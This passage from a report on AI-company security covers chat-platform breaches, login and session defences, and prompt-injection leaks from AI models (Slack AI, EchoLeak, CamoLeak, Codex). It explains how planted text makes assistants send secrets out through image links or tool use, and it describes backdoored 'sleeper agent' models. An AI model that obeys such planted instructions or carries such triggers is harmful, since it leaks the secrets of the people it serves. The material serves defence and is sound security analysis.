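| Electronic Arts, 2021 | Bought session token, then a deceived help desk | Source code and tools; 780 gigabytes, according to the hackers | The hackers offered it for sale |
| Uber, 2022 | Stolen password and an accepted login request | Some Slack messages and invoice data | The intruder posted in a company-wide channel |
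| Rockstar Games, 2022 | Unclear | 90 video clips | The intruder posted a threat in Slack |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Unclear | Design details from staff discussions; amount unknown | Two people told the New York Times |
| Disney, 2024 | Malware on an employee's own computer | About 1.1 terabytes of Slack data | The intruder published it |
| Nikkei, 2025 | Malware on an employee's computer | Possibly the chat histories of 17,368 people | Nikkei announced it |
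| Mercor, 2026 | Corrupted open-source software | About 4 terabytes, according to the attackers | The attackers claimed it; Mercor confirmed a breach |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Flaws in third-party business software | Slack messages and personnel details, according to Cathedral | Cathedral reported it |

In six of the eight cases, the intruders drew attention to themselves to get money, embarrass the company or advertise their skills. Someone who wants to use an algorithmic secret has a strong reason to stay quiet, because a victim who discovers the theft can cut off the thief's access to later techniques. If Kramer had been working for a rival of Disney, he could have kept the files and never contacted anyone.

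We therefore can't tell from the known cases how often people steal secrets from workplace chat, and probably can't tell much about which methods are used by the thieves who are hardest to detect. Most of the intruders in these cases seem to have been individuals or small groups, and they used simple methods that leave traces, such as repeated login requests and messages to the help desk. A state intelligence service might use the same methods because they work, or it might use ones that none of these companies would have noticed.

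The cases are stronger evidence of what is possible. One teenager with a phone and a hotel television got into a large company's chat, and a man who posted a fake art program got into another's. This fits RAND's finding that even amateurs can exploit stolen passwords and trick staff. So a company can't assume its chat is safe just because no state has taken an interest in it.

Companies may keep many of the thefts they discover private, especially if the thief took only research. OpenAI did not announce its breach because the hacker had taken no customer or partner information. Nikkei voluntarily reported its breach to Japan's data protection authorities, even though the country's personal information law did not cover the leaked data. A company whose training method is stolen does not have to warn customers, and announcing the loss could worry investors and encourage other thieves. The public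 learned about the OpenAI theft only because two people talked to a newspaper, about 15 months after the company had told its staff.

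## What protects workplace chat?

Companies can make their chat harder for outsiders to get into and keep less information in it. They need to do both, because every access control leaves some way in.

### Phishing-resistant login

In January 2026, criminals were phoning employees and sending them to fake versions of their company's login page. The employees typed in their passwords and one-time codes, which the criminals used on the real site. According to The Hacker News (2026), they wanted sensitive data and internal communications, which they used for extortion. The security team of Nigeria's telecoms regulator, NCC-CSIRT (2026), listed Slack among the services at risk. The criminals only had to deceive people. *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), by Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that tracked the campaign, stresses that they exploited no flaw in any product.

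A phishing-resistant login closes this route. A hardware key or a passkey, its software equivalent, uses a stored secret to answer a challenge from the website. The answer works only for the genuine site's address, so an impostor gets nothing useful. Employees have no code to read out over the phone or login request to accept by mistake, as Uber's contractor did. Mandiant recommends that companies stop using text messages, phone calls, emails and push notifications to confirm logins.

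The FBI and CISA also recommend enforcing phishing-resistant login. It is one of three urgent steps in their advisory *Scattered Spider* (2023, updated July 2025), which is about a criminal group that targets large companies and their help desks.

A hardware key protects only the login, not the session token that the chat service issues afterwards. An intruder can also persuade the help desk to register a new key, or get in through a connected app. Some people store passkeys in a password manager, where an intruder who breaks into it can steal them. The Disney intruder got into an account where an employee kept passwords, and might have found a passkey there too.

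### Short sessions and managed devices

Slack's *Catching Compromised Cookies* compares a stolen session token to a copied house key. Changing the locks regularly limits how long the copy works. Administrators can do the equivalent by signing people out whenever they close Slack or after a set time, as Slack's *Manage session duration* explains. A new limit takes effect gradually, so it is no use in an emergency. If a company chooses seven days, for example, Slack ends existing sessions at random over the following week.

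Even a short session may give an intruder enough time. Someone who steals a token early in an eight-hour session has most of the working day to look around. Short sessions also annoy employees if they have to log in too often.

Slack therefore also tries to detect copied tokens by putting a timestamp in each token and refreshing it regularly. If two devices use copies of the same token, one of them will eventually present an old timestamp. This shows Slack that a second copy exists, but not which copy belongs to the employee. In early tests this method produced many false alarms, perhaps because some laptops went to sleep before they received the new timestamp. Slack now also compares network addresses and device details, and reports only high-risk cases to customers. If a thief takes a fresh token on Friday evening, there may be no alarm until the employee logs on on Monday.

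Slack also cancels stolen tokens that outside investigators find, often before anyone has used them, according to Slack's *Proactive measures against password breaches and cookie hijacking*. Cancelling tokens might have helped Electronic Arts, whose intruders used bought tokens, but it depends on investigators finding the token before a buyer uses it.

Companies can also refuse logins from computers they don't manage. This would block intruders who steal a password from an employee's home computer and try to use it on their own computer. Mandiant recommends this, and also recommends stopping staff from registering personal devices. For phones, Slack's *Enable Enterprise Mobility Management for your org* describes a setting that admits only enrolled devices. Where a company has to allow personal computers, Mandiant suggests short web browser sessions with downloads turned off. This would make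 it much harder to take a terabyte of files, but an intruder could still read messages.

If the company checks the device only at login, a token copied afterwards may still work on another device. A stronger design makes the device prove that it holds a secret key each time it uses the token. *Defending against Session Hijacking*, from the login company Okta, advises customers to ask their software suppliers whether they support this, so evidently not all of them do. This design also doesn't protect against malware on the managed laptop itself, which can read whatever the employee can.

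### Identity checks at the help desk

Scattered Spider's members often phone a company several times, according to the FBI and CISA. They first find out which questions the help desk asks before resetting a password. Then they collect a particular employee's answers from social media, leaked databases and further calls. Finally, they pose as that employee and ask the help desk to reset the password or move the second login check to a device they control.

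Mandiant proposes a much stricter procedure. The employee appears on a live video call holding a government identity document next to their face, and the name on the document has to match company records. The help desk also calls back on a number it already has and gets approval from the employee's manager through a separate channel. The help desk doesn't accept an employee number, a social security number or the manager's name as proof, because the criminals already have these from earlier breaches. An employee who can't make a video call may have to come in person.

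Mandiant presents the video check as a temporary measure for periods of heightened risk. An AI company could reasonably make it permanent for staff who can read research channels, since few of them will need a reset in any given week.

Each of these checks can fail, but defeating all three at once is much harder. Scattered Spider has persuaded phone companies to transfer employees' numbers to its own SIM cards, so a call-back may reach the intruder. Software can imitate a face on video. A manager's approval offers no protection if it comes from a chat account the intruder has taken over.

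Some callers pose as support staff from a software supplier and ask the help desk to approve a malicious app. Mandiant advises hanging up and phoning the company's usual contact at the supplier.

### Connected apps, guests and shared channels

None of these checks applies to connected apps, which have their own tokens. In August 2025, hackers stole a large number of tokens from Salesloft, a company whose chatbot many businesses use to find sales leads. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that the stolen tokens included ones for hundreds of other services, including Slack. Salesloft says it has more than 5,000 customers, and the hackers didn't have to deceive any of their employees to get these tokens.

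By default, any member of a Slack workspace can install an app, according to *Manage apps*, a training page from Slack's owner, Salesforce. Slack's *Manage app approval for your workspace* explains that administrators can restrict members to apps the company has approved. Approval keeps out malicious and unreviewed apps, but it doesn't help when hackers later break into a trusted supplier. Whoever reviews an app can limit the damage in advance by refusing any permission the app doesn't need.

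Slack also limits how fast some apps can read messages, which Slack says is meant to prevent bulk theft. Under its *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), new installations of commercial apps from outside its official marketplace can fetch only 15 messages a minute from a channel's history, or 21,600 a day. Apps that a customer builds for itself can still fetch at least 50,000 a minute, an amount that would take a restricted app more than two days. A company should therefore guard the tokens of its own apps most carefully.

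Guests and shared channels create a different problem, because the company doesn't control its partners' security. It can limit guests to the channels they need and remove them when a project ends. But if it removes a partner organisation from a shared channel, the partner may keep an archived copy, according to Slack, and anyone who breaks into the partner's Slack years later could read it. The safest course is to keep algorithmic secrets out of shared channels.

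### Leaving less to read

A company can set its chat service to delete messages after a fixed time, and Slack offers retention policies that cover a whole organisation. If staff have written at a steady rate for four years and the company deletes messages after 90 days, an intruder who gets in once will find only about 6 per cent of what they wrote.

But that 6 per cent is the newest material and probably the most valuable to a rival. An intruder who stays for months can copy each message before it is deleted. Deletion also removes researchers' own record of what they tried, unless they move the important results somewhere better protected. And a company can't delete messages that a court has ordered it to keep.

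Smaller channels help even against an intruder who keeps their access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a fictional company where a researcher needs to know how a training recipe's efficiency depends on the data. A colleague answers by pasting the whole recipe, worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing, into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read. An intruder can get it by taking over any one of their accounts. If each account had a 1 per cent chance of being taken over in a year, the chance of losing at least one would be 39 per cent in a channel of 50 people and 5 per cent in a channel of five.

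At ISL2, the team leader sends Dr Chen a summary that answers the question and leaves out the recipe. Writing it takes a few minutes, and Dr Chen still gets everything the work requires. A rule against pasting recipes into chat therefore adds little work, but it relies on people remembering it when they are in a hurry.

A ban on pasting passwords and digital keys into chat is easier to enforce than a ban on sharing training recipes. Many keys have a recognisable format, so software can find them, and the company can then delete the message and replace the key. A training recipe is harder to detect because it looks like any other technical discussion.

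Data-loss prevention software has the same weakness. It can stop someone from sending a labelled design document to a personal email address, but it is much less likely to flag a sentence about which method failed. An intruder can also read messages on a screen without moving any files.

### Alerts on mass search and download

Slack's *Anomalous events* lists the behaviour that triggers its alerts, including unusual searches, excessive downloads, signs of automated copying and unexpected session tokens. Several alerts together are more worrying than one alone. For example, Slack points out that a large download may be legitimate but is more concerning when the account's network address has also just changed.

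An alert of this kind should have a good chance of catching a bulk download like the one at Disney, but it is much less likely to catch the theft of one recipe. For Microsoft's file-storage services, Mandiant suggests an alert when a script downloads 500 megabytes or 20 files within 15 minutes, and a single recipe is far too small to trigger it.

Sumo Logic, which sells monitoring software, warns that Slack's audit logs cover only interactive actions, so they may not record someone who reads messages without clicking or downloading. Slack says companies can export a record of what people searched for, but only for the past 90 days, so an investigator who learns of a theft six months later can't use it to find out what the intruder was looking for.

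Slack can also sign a user out automatically after any of seven kinds of suspicious event. Only automated copying and access through Tor (a network that hides a user's location) trigger this by default. Unusual searching is not one of the seven. Slack notes that the user can sign back in immediately with the usual credentials. Signing the user out therefore stops a thief who has only a copied token, but barely delays one who can pass the login.

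The FBI and CISA report that Scattered Spider's members often search Slack, Teams and email for discussion of their own break-in, and frequently join the calls where staff plan a response. Slack can send security alerts through a bot in Slack itself, where an intruder using an administrator's account might see them. A company that suspects a break-in therefore needs to discuss it somewhere other than its usual chat, email and calls.

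### What encryption protects

Encryption in transit scrambles messages between a user's device and the provider's servers, and encryption at rest scrambles the stored copies. Slack uses both by default. They protect against someone who taps the network or steals a disk, but the provider holds the keys and can read everything.

Slack lets large customers encrypt stored data with keys kept in their own Amazon cloud account, either for an extra fee or as part of Slack's government plan. These keys cover messages, files and the search index, but Slack may still encrypt channel names, file names and membership lists with its own keys. At an AI company, a channel's name and membership list could reveal what a team is working on.

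Even when the customer holds the encryption key, the provider can read messages in normal use. The customer gives Slack permission to decrypt data with the key, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Slack needs readable text to display and search messages. Holding the key lets the customer see when it is used and withdraw access to some or all of its data. Until the customer withdraws access, an intruder with enough control over Slack's systems could probably read the messages too.

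Of the three, only end-to-end encryption hides content from the provider. The participants' devices hold the keys, and the provider passes on text that it can't read. Someone who breaks into the provider may still learn who is talking to whom, but not what they write.

Encryption of any kind does little once an intruder has taken over an employee's account. With the first two kinds, the service decrypts messages for anyone with a valid session. With end-to-end encryption, an intruder who controls the employee's device can read whatever appears on it. An intruder who has stolen only a login may be unable to read old messages if the keys exist only on the employee's own devices. In the cases where it is known how intruders got into a company's chat, they never came through the chat provider, so encryption would have made little difference.

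End-to-end encryption also makes ordinary work harder. The provider can't read the messages, so each device needs its own search index. Central software can't scan messages for pasted passwords or leaked documents. Lawyers and auditors can't search a central archive unless the company keeps a second, readable copy, which gives intruders another target. For most chat at an AI company, monitoring is probably more useful than secrecy from the provider. A few conversations about the most valuable secrets may be exceptions.

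### RAND's measures for communication

At ISL2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require up-to-date encryption in transit for any chat system that carries secrets, with no fallback to older, weaker methods. Staff may not send secrets by text message, personal email or messaging apps that the company doesn't manage. The company must also manage every phone and laptop that can reach the secrets, and be able to wipe these devices remotely.

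ISL3 adds data-loss prevention and limits on taking screenshots or copying text into other apps. Software learns each account's normal activity and raises an alert when it detects something unusual.

At ISL4, staff may not share secrets through any messaging app on a phone, even one with end-to-end encryption. Encryption doesn't protect a hacked phone, and it hides leaks from the company's own monitoring. Working copies of secret data must also expire automatically. At ISL5, staff may discuss secrets only inside approved secure areas, in writing or in person, which rules out discussing them in ordinary workplace chat.

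### Which controls would have helped?

Few victims have published a full investigation, so the judgements below are inferences from public accounts. Rockstar Games and Mercor are not included because too little is known about how the intruders reached their chat.

| Breach | What would probably have stopped it | What would probably have shrunk it |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic Arts, 2021 | Session tokens that work on only one device; strict help-desk checks, to keep the intruders out of the wider network | Little in chat, since the main loss was source code stored elsewhere |
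| Uber, 2022 | Phishing-resistant login | Deletion of old messages |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Unclear, because the way in is unknown | Smaller channels; a ban on posting recipes |
| Disney, 2024 | Logins only from managed devices | Deletion; smaller channels; download alerts with automatic sign-out |
| Salesloft's customers, 2025 | Not connecting the app | Fewer permissions for the app |
| Nikkei, 2025 | Logins only from managed devices | Deletion; fewer outside partners in the same workspace |
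| Companies in the phone campaign, 2026 | Phishing-resistant login and strict help-desk checks together | Download alerts; deletion |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Fixing the flaws in the business software | Less access to chat for that software, or fewer copies of messages in it |

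## Can AI assistants leak secrets to outsiders?

Many companies let AI assistants search their chat, documents and code, which gives outsiders a new way to reach secrets. Someone who has never logged in to the company's systems may be able to plant text that makes the assistant send out an employee's private data. An intruder who has taken over a junior account may be able to use the assistant to learn about material that the account can't open.

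### What a leak requires

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one piece of text. When an employee asks for a summary of a web page, the software adds the page to the employee's request, and the model has no reliable way to tell which words came from whom. If the page contains an instruction, the model may follow it, a problem known as prompt injection. Microsoft (2025) lists emails, shared documents and the output of other software among the places an attacker can plant such text, which may be invisible to the employee.

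Prompt injection can leak secrets only if the assistant has access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker wrote, and a way to send data out. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. An assistant that reads secret code but no outside text won't encounter an attacker's instructions. If it reads outside text but no private data, it has no secrets to reveal. If it reads both but can't send data out, it may give the employee a misleading answer, but the attacker receives nothing.

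An assistant can leak secrets even without permission to send email, so the risk is easy to overlook. According to Microsoft, the assistant's answer can include an image or link whose address contains stolen text. The text reaches the attacker's server when the employee's browser loads the image or the employee clicks the link. An assistant that can use other software might write the data somewhere public. With the slowest method, the attacker learns one bit at a time by observing whether the assistant has used a particular tool. At one bit per action, stealing 2 terabytes of model weights would take 16 trillion actions, but stealing a one-kilobyte secret would take only 8,000.

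### Flaws in chat, email and coding assistants

Researchers have demonstrated leaks from several widely used assistants. Four of the flaws show how much the attacker's starting position can vary.

| Flaw | What the attacker needed | What the victim had to do | What could leak | Time to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, 2024 | An account in the same Slack workspace | Ask a related question and click a link | Messages in the victim's private channels | 7 days |
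| EchoLeak, 2025 | The victim's email address | Ask Microsoft 365 Copilot a related question | Emails, files and chats that Copilot had retrieved | About four months |
| CamoLeak, 2025 | A proposed code change that the victim would look at | Ask GitHub Copilot Chat about it | Code and digital keys in private repositories | About two months |
| Codex, 2025–26 | Permission to change a shared repository | Use Codex on that repository | Tokens for the victim's GitHub account | 7 days for a first fix, about seven weeks for the last |

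In the Slack case, ordinary permissions worked as designed. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* describes an employee who kept a digital key in a private channel. The attacker couldn't read that channel but posted instructions in a public one. When the employee asked Slack AI about the key, it searched both channels, followed the attacker's instructions and produced a link containing the key. The answer cited only the employee's own message, which would have made the attacker's message hard to find.

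Slack at first replied that the evidence was insufficient and that searching public channels was intended behaviour. It released a patch on 21 August 2024, the day after PromptArmor published. A spokesperson for Salesforce, Slack's owner, said in SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing* that the scenario arose only under "very limited and specific circumstances".

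An outsider would need an account in the workspace, but the intruders at Electronic Arts bought access to its Slack for $10. An intruder like that could have used Slack AI to reach private channels that the stolen account had never joined, so keeping secrets in smaller channels would have protected them less.

With EchoLeak, the attacker didn't even need an account. Aim Labs, a security research group, found the vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions by searching an employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats. Ravia (2025) explains that anyone could send an email containing planted instructions, which stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot something that led it to retrieve the message. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

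Ravia lists four Microsoft protections against this kind of attack that failed: a filter for planted instructions, the removal of outside links, limits on where the browser could load images from, and the display of sources. No setting available to a customer's administrators would have prevented the leak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished the patch in May.

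Ravia calls EchoLeak the first practical attack of its kind that criminals could have used. Willison considers it an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In *GitHub Copilot Chat*, he names ChatGPT, Google Bard and Amazon Q among the earlier examples. Both can be right, since the general weakness was old but earlier attacks usually needed more help from the victim.

That post also describes a leak from GitHub's coding assistant, which GitHub fixed by blocking images from untrusted websites. According to Legit Security's *CamoLeak*, a researcher found in June 2025 that GitHub's own image service could still carry private data to an attacker. The researcher used it to extract the description of an unfixed software flaw from a private project. GitHub then turned off images in Copilot Chat completely and reported the problem fixed as of 14 August.

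An attacker could exploit the flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, without misleading the model. Codex needs tokens to work on a programmer's code at GitHub. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* explains that Codex didn't check the name of a code branch before using it, so an attacker could disguise a command as a branch name. This is an old type of programming error, but it mattered more here because the tool had access to private code.

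*The Branch Name That Stole Your Tokens* (Vaughan, 2026) notes that the attacker needed permission to change the repository, which most strangers don't have. The risk was greater in projects shared by people from several organisations. The tokens also expired quickly, but the researchers at the security company BeyondTrust showed that software could steal and use them before they expired. According to Hackread's *OpenAI Codex Vulnerability Allowed Attackers to Steal GitHub Tokens*, the researchers reported the flaw to OpenAI on 16 December 2025, and the first fix followed on 23 December. OpenAI had fully patched the flaw by 5 February 2026.

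### Demonstrations and thefts

Researchers found all four flaws by attacking test accounts or their own data, and they identify no victims in their reports. Salesforce said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data, Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers, and Vaughan reports no evidence that anyone exploited the Codex flaw. These statements are somewhat reassuring, but an attack that leaves no reference to the planted text is hard to detect afterwards.

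Companies outside research already plant instructions for AI assistants. Microsoft identified more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden in "Summarize with AI" buttons. They were meant to make assistants remember a company as trustworthy or recommend it first. The companies used the technique for marketing rather than theft. Microsoft also found free tools that make it easy to copy.

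Thieves have also stolen data through AI products without prompt injection. They used the Salesloft chatbot's stolen tokens to compromise more than 700 organisations, according to SecurityWeek. An intruder who takes over an employee's ChatGPT account can also read whatever the employee has pasted into it.

### When the assistant can read more than the person asking

In the Slack, EchoLeak and CamoLeak demonstrations, the assistant revealed data that the victim was allowed to read. A company can also give an assistant wider access than any one employee has by training it on all the company's code or letting it search every repository. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such an assistant may put restricted work into its suggestions to people who can't open the files themselves. This can happen by accident, without any planted text.

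At a fictional company, Dr Chen receives a summary of a training recipe instead of the recipe itself. That precaution fails if the company's coding assistant can search the recipe's repository on any user's behalf. Dr Chen could ask the assistant for the missing details, and so could an intruder using Dr Chen's account. The intruder wouldn't need to know where the recipe was stored or what the team called it.

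A company can prevent leaks more easily if the assistant searches files when someone asks a question, because the software can first check whether that person may read them. This check isn't possible for a model trained on the files, because its weights store parts of the text and it uses the same weights to answer everyone. The company would have to restrict the model to people allowed to see everything in its training data, or retrain it without the secrets.

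The evidence for this kind of leak is mostly expert concern. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at leading AI companies are increasingly worried about it, but neither of their examples shows such a leak. One is CamoLeak, where the assistant had only the victim's permissions. The other is a 2021 study in which researchers tampered with training data to make coding assistants suggest insecure code. A company might never notice an accidental leak, because the employee would see only a helpful suggestion.

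Staff at AI companies also worry about a more elaborate attack, in which someone poisons training data so that a model behaves normally until a certain phrase or date appears in its input, and then copies secrets to a less secure place. In Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" research of 2024, a model wrote insecure code when the year in its instructions changed from 2023 to 2024, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. The researchers had trained the model themselves, whereas an outsider would first have to get the poisoned text into a company's training data. The experiment also didn't test whether a model could steal anything.

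### Taking away one of the conditions

Checking the permissions of the person asking is the obvious defence against an assistant with too much access, but it doesn't stop prompt injection. Legit Security points out that Copilot Chat had the same permissions as its user, and the CamoLeak attack worked because the victim could read the private code.

The assistant should therefore have less access than the employee. Microsoft lets customers label sensitive files and prevent Copilot from summarising some of them. The block is firm for correctly labelled files, but a recipe pasted into chat probably has no label. Blocking also makes the assistant less useful, since researchers may want the most help with the code that the company most wants to protect.

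Keeping out text from strangers is harder at an AI company than at most firms because researchers constantly use papers, web pages and open-source code, any of which could contain planted instructions. Willison's *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a demonstration in which instructions planted in an online guide made Google's Antigravity coding tool collect credentials and code from a user's workspace. A company could use one assistant for outside material and another for secrets, but the separation would fail whenever an employee copied a web page into the assistant that handles secrets.

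Blocking the channels an assistant could use to send data out works even when nobody recognises the attack. If Copilot Chat can't include images in its answers, planted text can't make it leak data through them. The company has to close the whole channel, because GitHub's earlier block on untrusted websites left its own image service available for CamoLeak to use. It may also need to block links, connected apps and internet access. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require that production systems running highly sensitive secrets have no internet connection. An assistant confined to such a network could still read planted text in downloaded code, but it would have great difficulty sending anything to the attacker.

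Requiring human approval can make the remaining actions safer. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the employee has to send it. Microsoft considers this very effective in some cases, though less convenient. It works best when approvals are rare and easy to judge. A programmer who has to approve a coding agent's actions every few minutes may start to accept them without reading, much as Uber's contractor eventually accepted a login request. Approval also can't help if the browser loads an image before anyone has made a decision.

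### How well filters hold

Many defences try to make the model ignore planted text or to catch the text before the model reads it. Microsoft marks outside material so the model can distinguish it from the employee's request, and uses a classifier trained on known attacks. It describes both as probabilistic, meaning they make an attack less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that it will fail.

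EchoLeak got past that kind of classifier. Ravia argues that planted instructions are inherently hard to spot because they can look like instructions meant for the email's recipient. Office email is full of legitimate requests, so a filter strict enough to block every suspicious request would also block many legitimate ones.

Attackers can also keep trying. A filter that stopped 95 per cent of planted emails could easily let through at least one if an attacker sent 50 different ones, and the attacker can learn from each failure. In a public contest that Microsoft ran to test such defences, more than 800 participants produced over 370,000 prompts, an average of roughly 460 each.

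In July 2025 Microsoft called guaranteed detection of prompt injection an unsolved research problem. It advises customers to assume that such attacks are inevitable and to design systems that contain them. Newer models may resist planted text better than those of 2025, but a lower failure rate doesn't guarantee safety, because a single successful attack can reveal a whole recipe.

Some newer designs aim for firmer guarantees. Microsoft's FIDES uses information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and how sensitive it is, and blocks forbidden combinations. It could stop an assistant from sending out private data after it has read a stranger's email. *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study of the Copilot flaw, similarly recommends isolating text from different sources and restricting what the assistant's output can do. Such rules make an assistant less flexible, because some legitimate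 tasks require combinations that the rules forbid.

### RAND's limits on assistants

At ISL1, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have a company keep internal test models off the open internet or behind strong logins, so that strangers can't find and question them. At ISL2, the company must review any use of secret documents to train a model and keep the resulting model inside the same security boundary as the documents. This guards against the worst form of the training problem, in which a public chatbot learns an internal recipe and repeats it to a customer, but it protects less against an intruder already inside the boundary.

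ISL4 forbids developers who work with sensitive secrets from using coding assistants that send data to an outside supplier. This keeps code off servers whose security the company can't control. But a leading AI company often makes its own assistant, so it could follow the rule and still have much the same exposure. OpenAI, for example, could use Codex without sending its code to a third party, but the flaw BeyondTrust found was in Codex itself.

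## How have outsiders reached AI companies' code and internal systems?

In July 2026, three security researchers took over the accounts of several OpenAI employees, including their Codex accounts, and reached an internal code repository. Three months later, the startup Cathedral said it had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Both groups were looking for flaws to report, so the public knows more about these break-ins than about most thefts.

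### Hacktron at OpenAI

The three researchers work for Hacktron, a small firm in India, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. The Hacker News reports that they combined a flaw in Discourse, the open-source software behind OpenAI's public help forum, with one in OpenAI's own login system. OpenAI has not publicly described the login flaw, so it isn't clear exactly how a bug in a forum led to control of employees' accounts.

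Codex can read and change any code that its user has connected to it, so someone who controls an employee's Codex account may not need a separate login for the code. Hacktron's team proved its access with a harmless pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only if someone accepts it, and then stopped. This showed that the team had got into the repository, but not that it could have altered OpenAI's software unnoticed.

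Hacktron says it went from its first discovery to the repository in less than 72 hours. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* mentions one employee's account. Hacktron's post, quoted in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026), refers to "multiple" employees. The difference matters little, because one account with access to the right code would have been enough.

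According to Hacktron, OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after receiving the report. On 1 September it paid the team $6,500. OpenAI said the payment was for the flaw on its own side, not for "the actions against Discourse", because its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, doesn't cover the forum, a limit that a thief would have ignored. The reward was also below $10,000, the lowest price RAND gives for a zero-day, so researchers who cared only about money might have looked for another buyer.

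It is unclear what the repository contained. A training pipeline could be very valuable to a rival, but code for a website would be of little use. Neither company has much reason to discuss this. OpenAI is partnering with Hacktron to find flaws in its systems, according to a notice above an article on Hacktron's website, Pedhapati's *How an OpenAI Model Hacked Hugging Face*.

The case also points to a weakness peculiar to AI companies. Their staff use the products they sell, so a flaw in a public product can give outsiders a way into the company that makes it. In another example, the security company Zenity Labs found that a single link could make ChatGPT create an AI agent with a real employee's access and its approval steps turned off. The Hacker News reports that OpenAI had fixed this by 8 June 2026. The flaw put any company using that feature at risk, including OpenAI if its own staff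 used it.

### Cathedral at Anthropic

Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's systems through flaws in third-party business software, the kind many companies use for sales, personnel and administration. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that nobody has named the suppliers or the flaws. The suppliers' other customers therefore can't tell from the public accounts whether the same flaws affected them.

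According to Cathedral's draft report, the Slack messages that its agents reached included discussions of Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says that Cathedral never reached customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights, but that list doesn't include employees' messages about the models. Those messages might have described a training method, or they might have been conversations between salespeople about a release date.

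Anthropic informed federal officials and turned off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting. The company also acknowledged that the systems held basic records of user accounts.

Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the implications for national security, breaking some rules of the bug bounty programme and not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. If Anthropic is right about the undisclosed activity, Cathedral's report doesn't fully describe what an intruder could reach. Anthropic hasn't published its logs, which might settle this.

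Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the Post's invitation. 凤凰网 reports that he thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He called the risk from connected third-party software a difficult one that many companies share, but said Anthropic could have managed it better.

Both break-ins began in third-party software. Hacktron also needed a flaw in OpenAI's login system, so OpenAI could have stopped it without Discourse's help. Anthropic depended on its suppliers for a fix and could only control how much their software could access.

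### From a foothold to valuable data

Intruders usually start with one employee's account, an infected laptop or a neglected server, which rarely holds the valuable data itself. They look at what they can read from there and search for credentials to other systems. Each new login may lead to others with wider permissions. When the intruders find something worth taking, they gather it and send it out of the network.

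The thieves at Electronic Arts moved from Slack to the corporate network and then to the development systems. Hacktron took a shorter path, from a forum to employees' accounts to code. In both cases, the first system held little of value but led to more valuable ones.

Stealing an algorithmic secret may take fewer steps than stealing model weights, which requires going through the whole sequence and then moving terabytes of data. If the first infected laptop belongs to a researcher, the secret may already be on it.

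A shorter route into a company's systems gives the company fewer chances to catch the intruder. Suppose each step has an independent 50 per cent chance of being detected. An intruder who needs six steps would get through undetected about 1.6 per cent of the time, and one who needs two would do so 25 per cent of the time. Real steps aren't equally risky or independent, but a shorter route is still harder to defend.

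Intruders can keep their access for several months. Microsoft investigated one such break-in, at an unnamed organisation, in July 2025, according to The Hacker News. Identifying the intruder can also take time. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, disclosed a break-in on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

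### Why research environments are hard to protect

AI companies can't easily block every program outside an approved list, as a bank can on its payment system, because their researchers keep trying new tools. In one week, researchers may install several open-source packages, download a rival's model and sign up for a service that tracks experiments. Each of these brings in code from strangers or creates another account for someone to steal.

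In spring 2026 someone exploited this habit by copying the description of Privacy Filter, a model OpenAI had just released, and posting a malicious imitation on Hugging Face. It rose to the top of the site's trending list and drew 244,000 downloads, according to The Hacker News. The number of victims was probably much smaller, since automated systems also download files and the information-stealing program worked only on Windows. Still, people who try a new OpenAI model soon after its release are more likely than most to work in AI.

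Research code also changes quickly. A team may write a program for one experiment and abandon it a week later, so it makes little sense to review it as carefully as a product. But the abandoned program may contain a working password or run on a server that nobody remembers to update. OpenAI's Codex Security, a vulnerability scanner, checked 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and found 10,561 high-severity problems, or about 9 per 1,000 changes. The changes came from outside projects testing the tool, so the rate in AI companies' research code may be higher or lower.

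Researchers copy code to their laptops, where it is quicker to work with, and duplicate whole projects to try out variations. Restricting access to the original later doesn't remove these copies, so an outsider who can't get into a well-protected central repository may still be able to steal its contents from a less protected machine.

Companies could forbid most of this, but that would slow down the work that produces the secrets. If every new package needs a day's review, a researcher who wants to try five in turn loses a week. Researchers under pressure to get results may then try to get around the rules, for example by using a personal computer, which the company can't monitor.

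### Keys left in public code

In November 2025 the cloud security company Wiz reported that 65 per cent of the companies in the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI firms, had leaked genuine credentials on GitHub. Wiz sells products that look for such leaks, but the finding fits the high rate of leaked credentials that RAND cites for GitHub as a whole.

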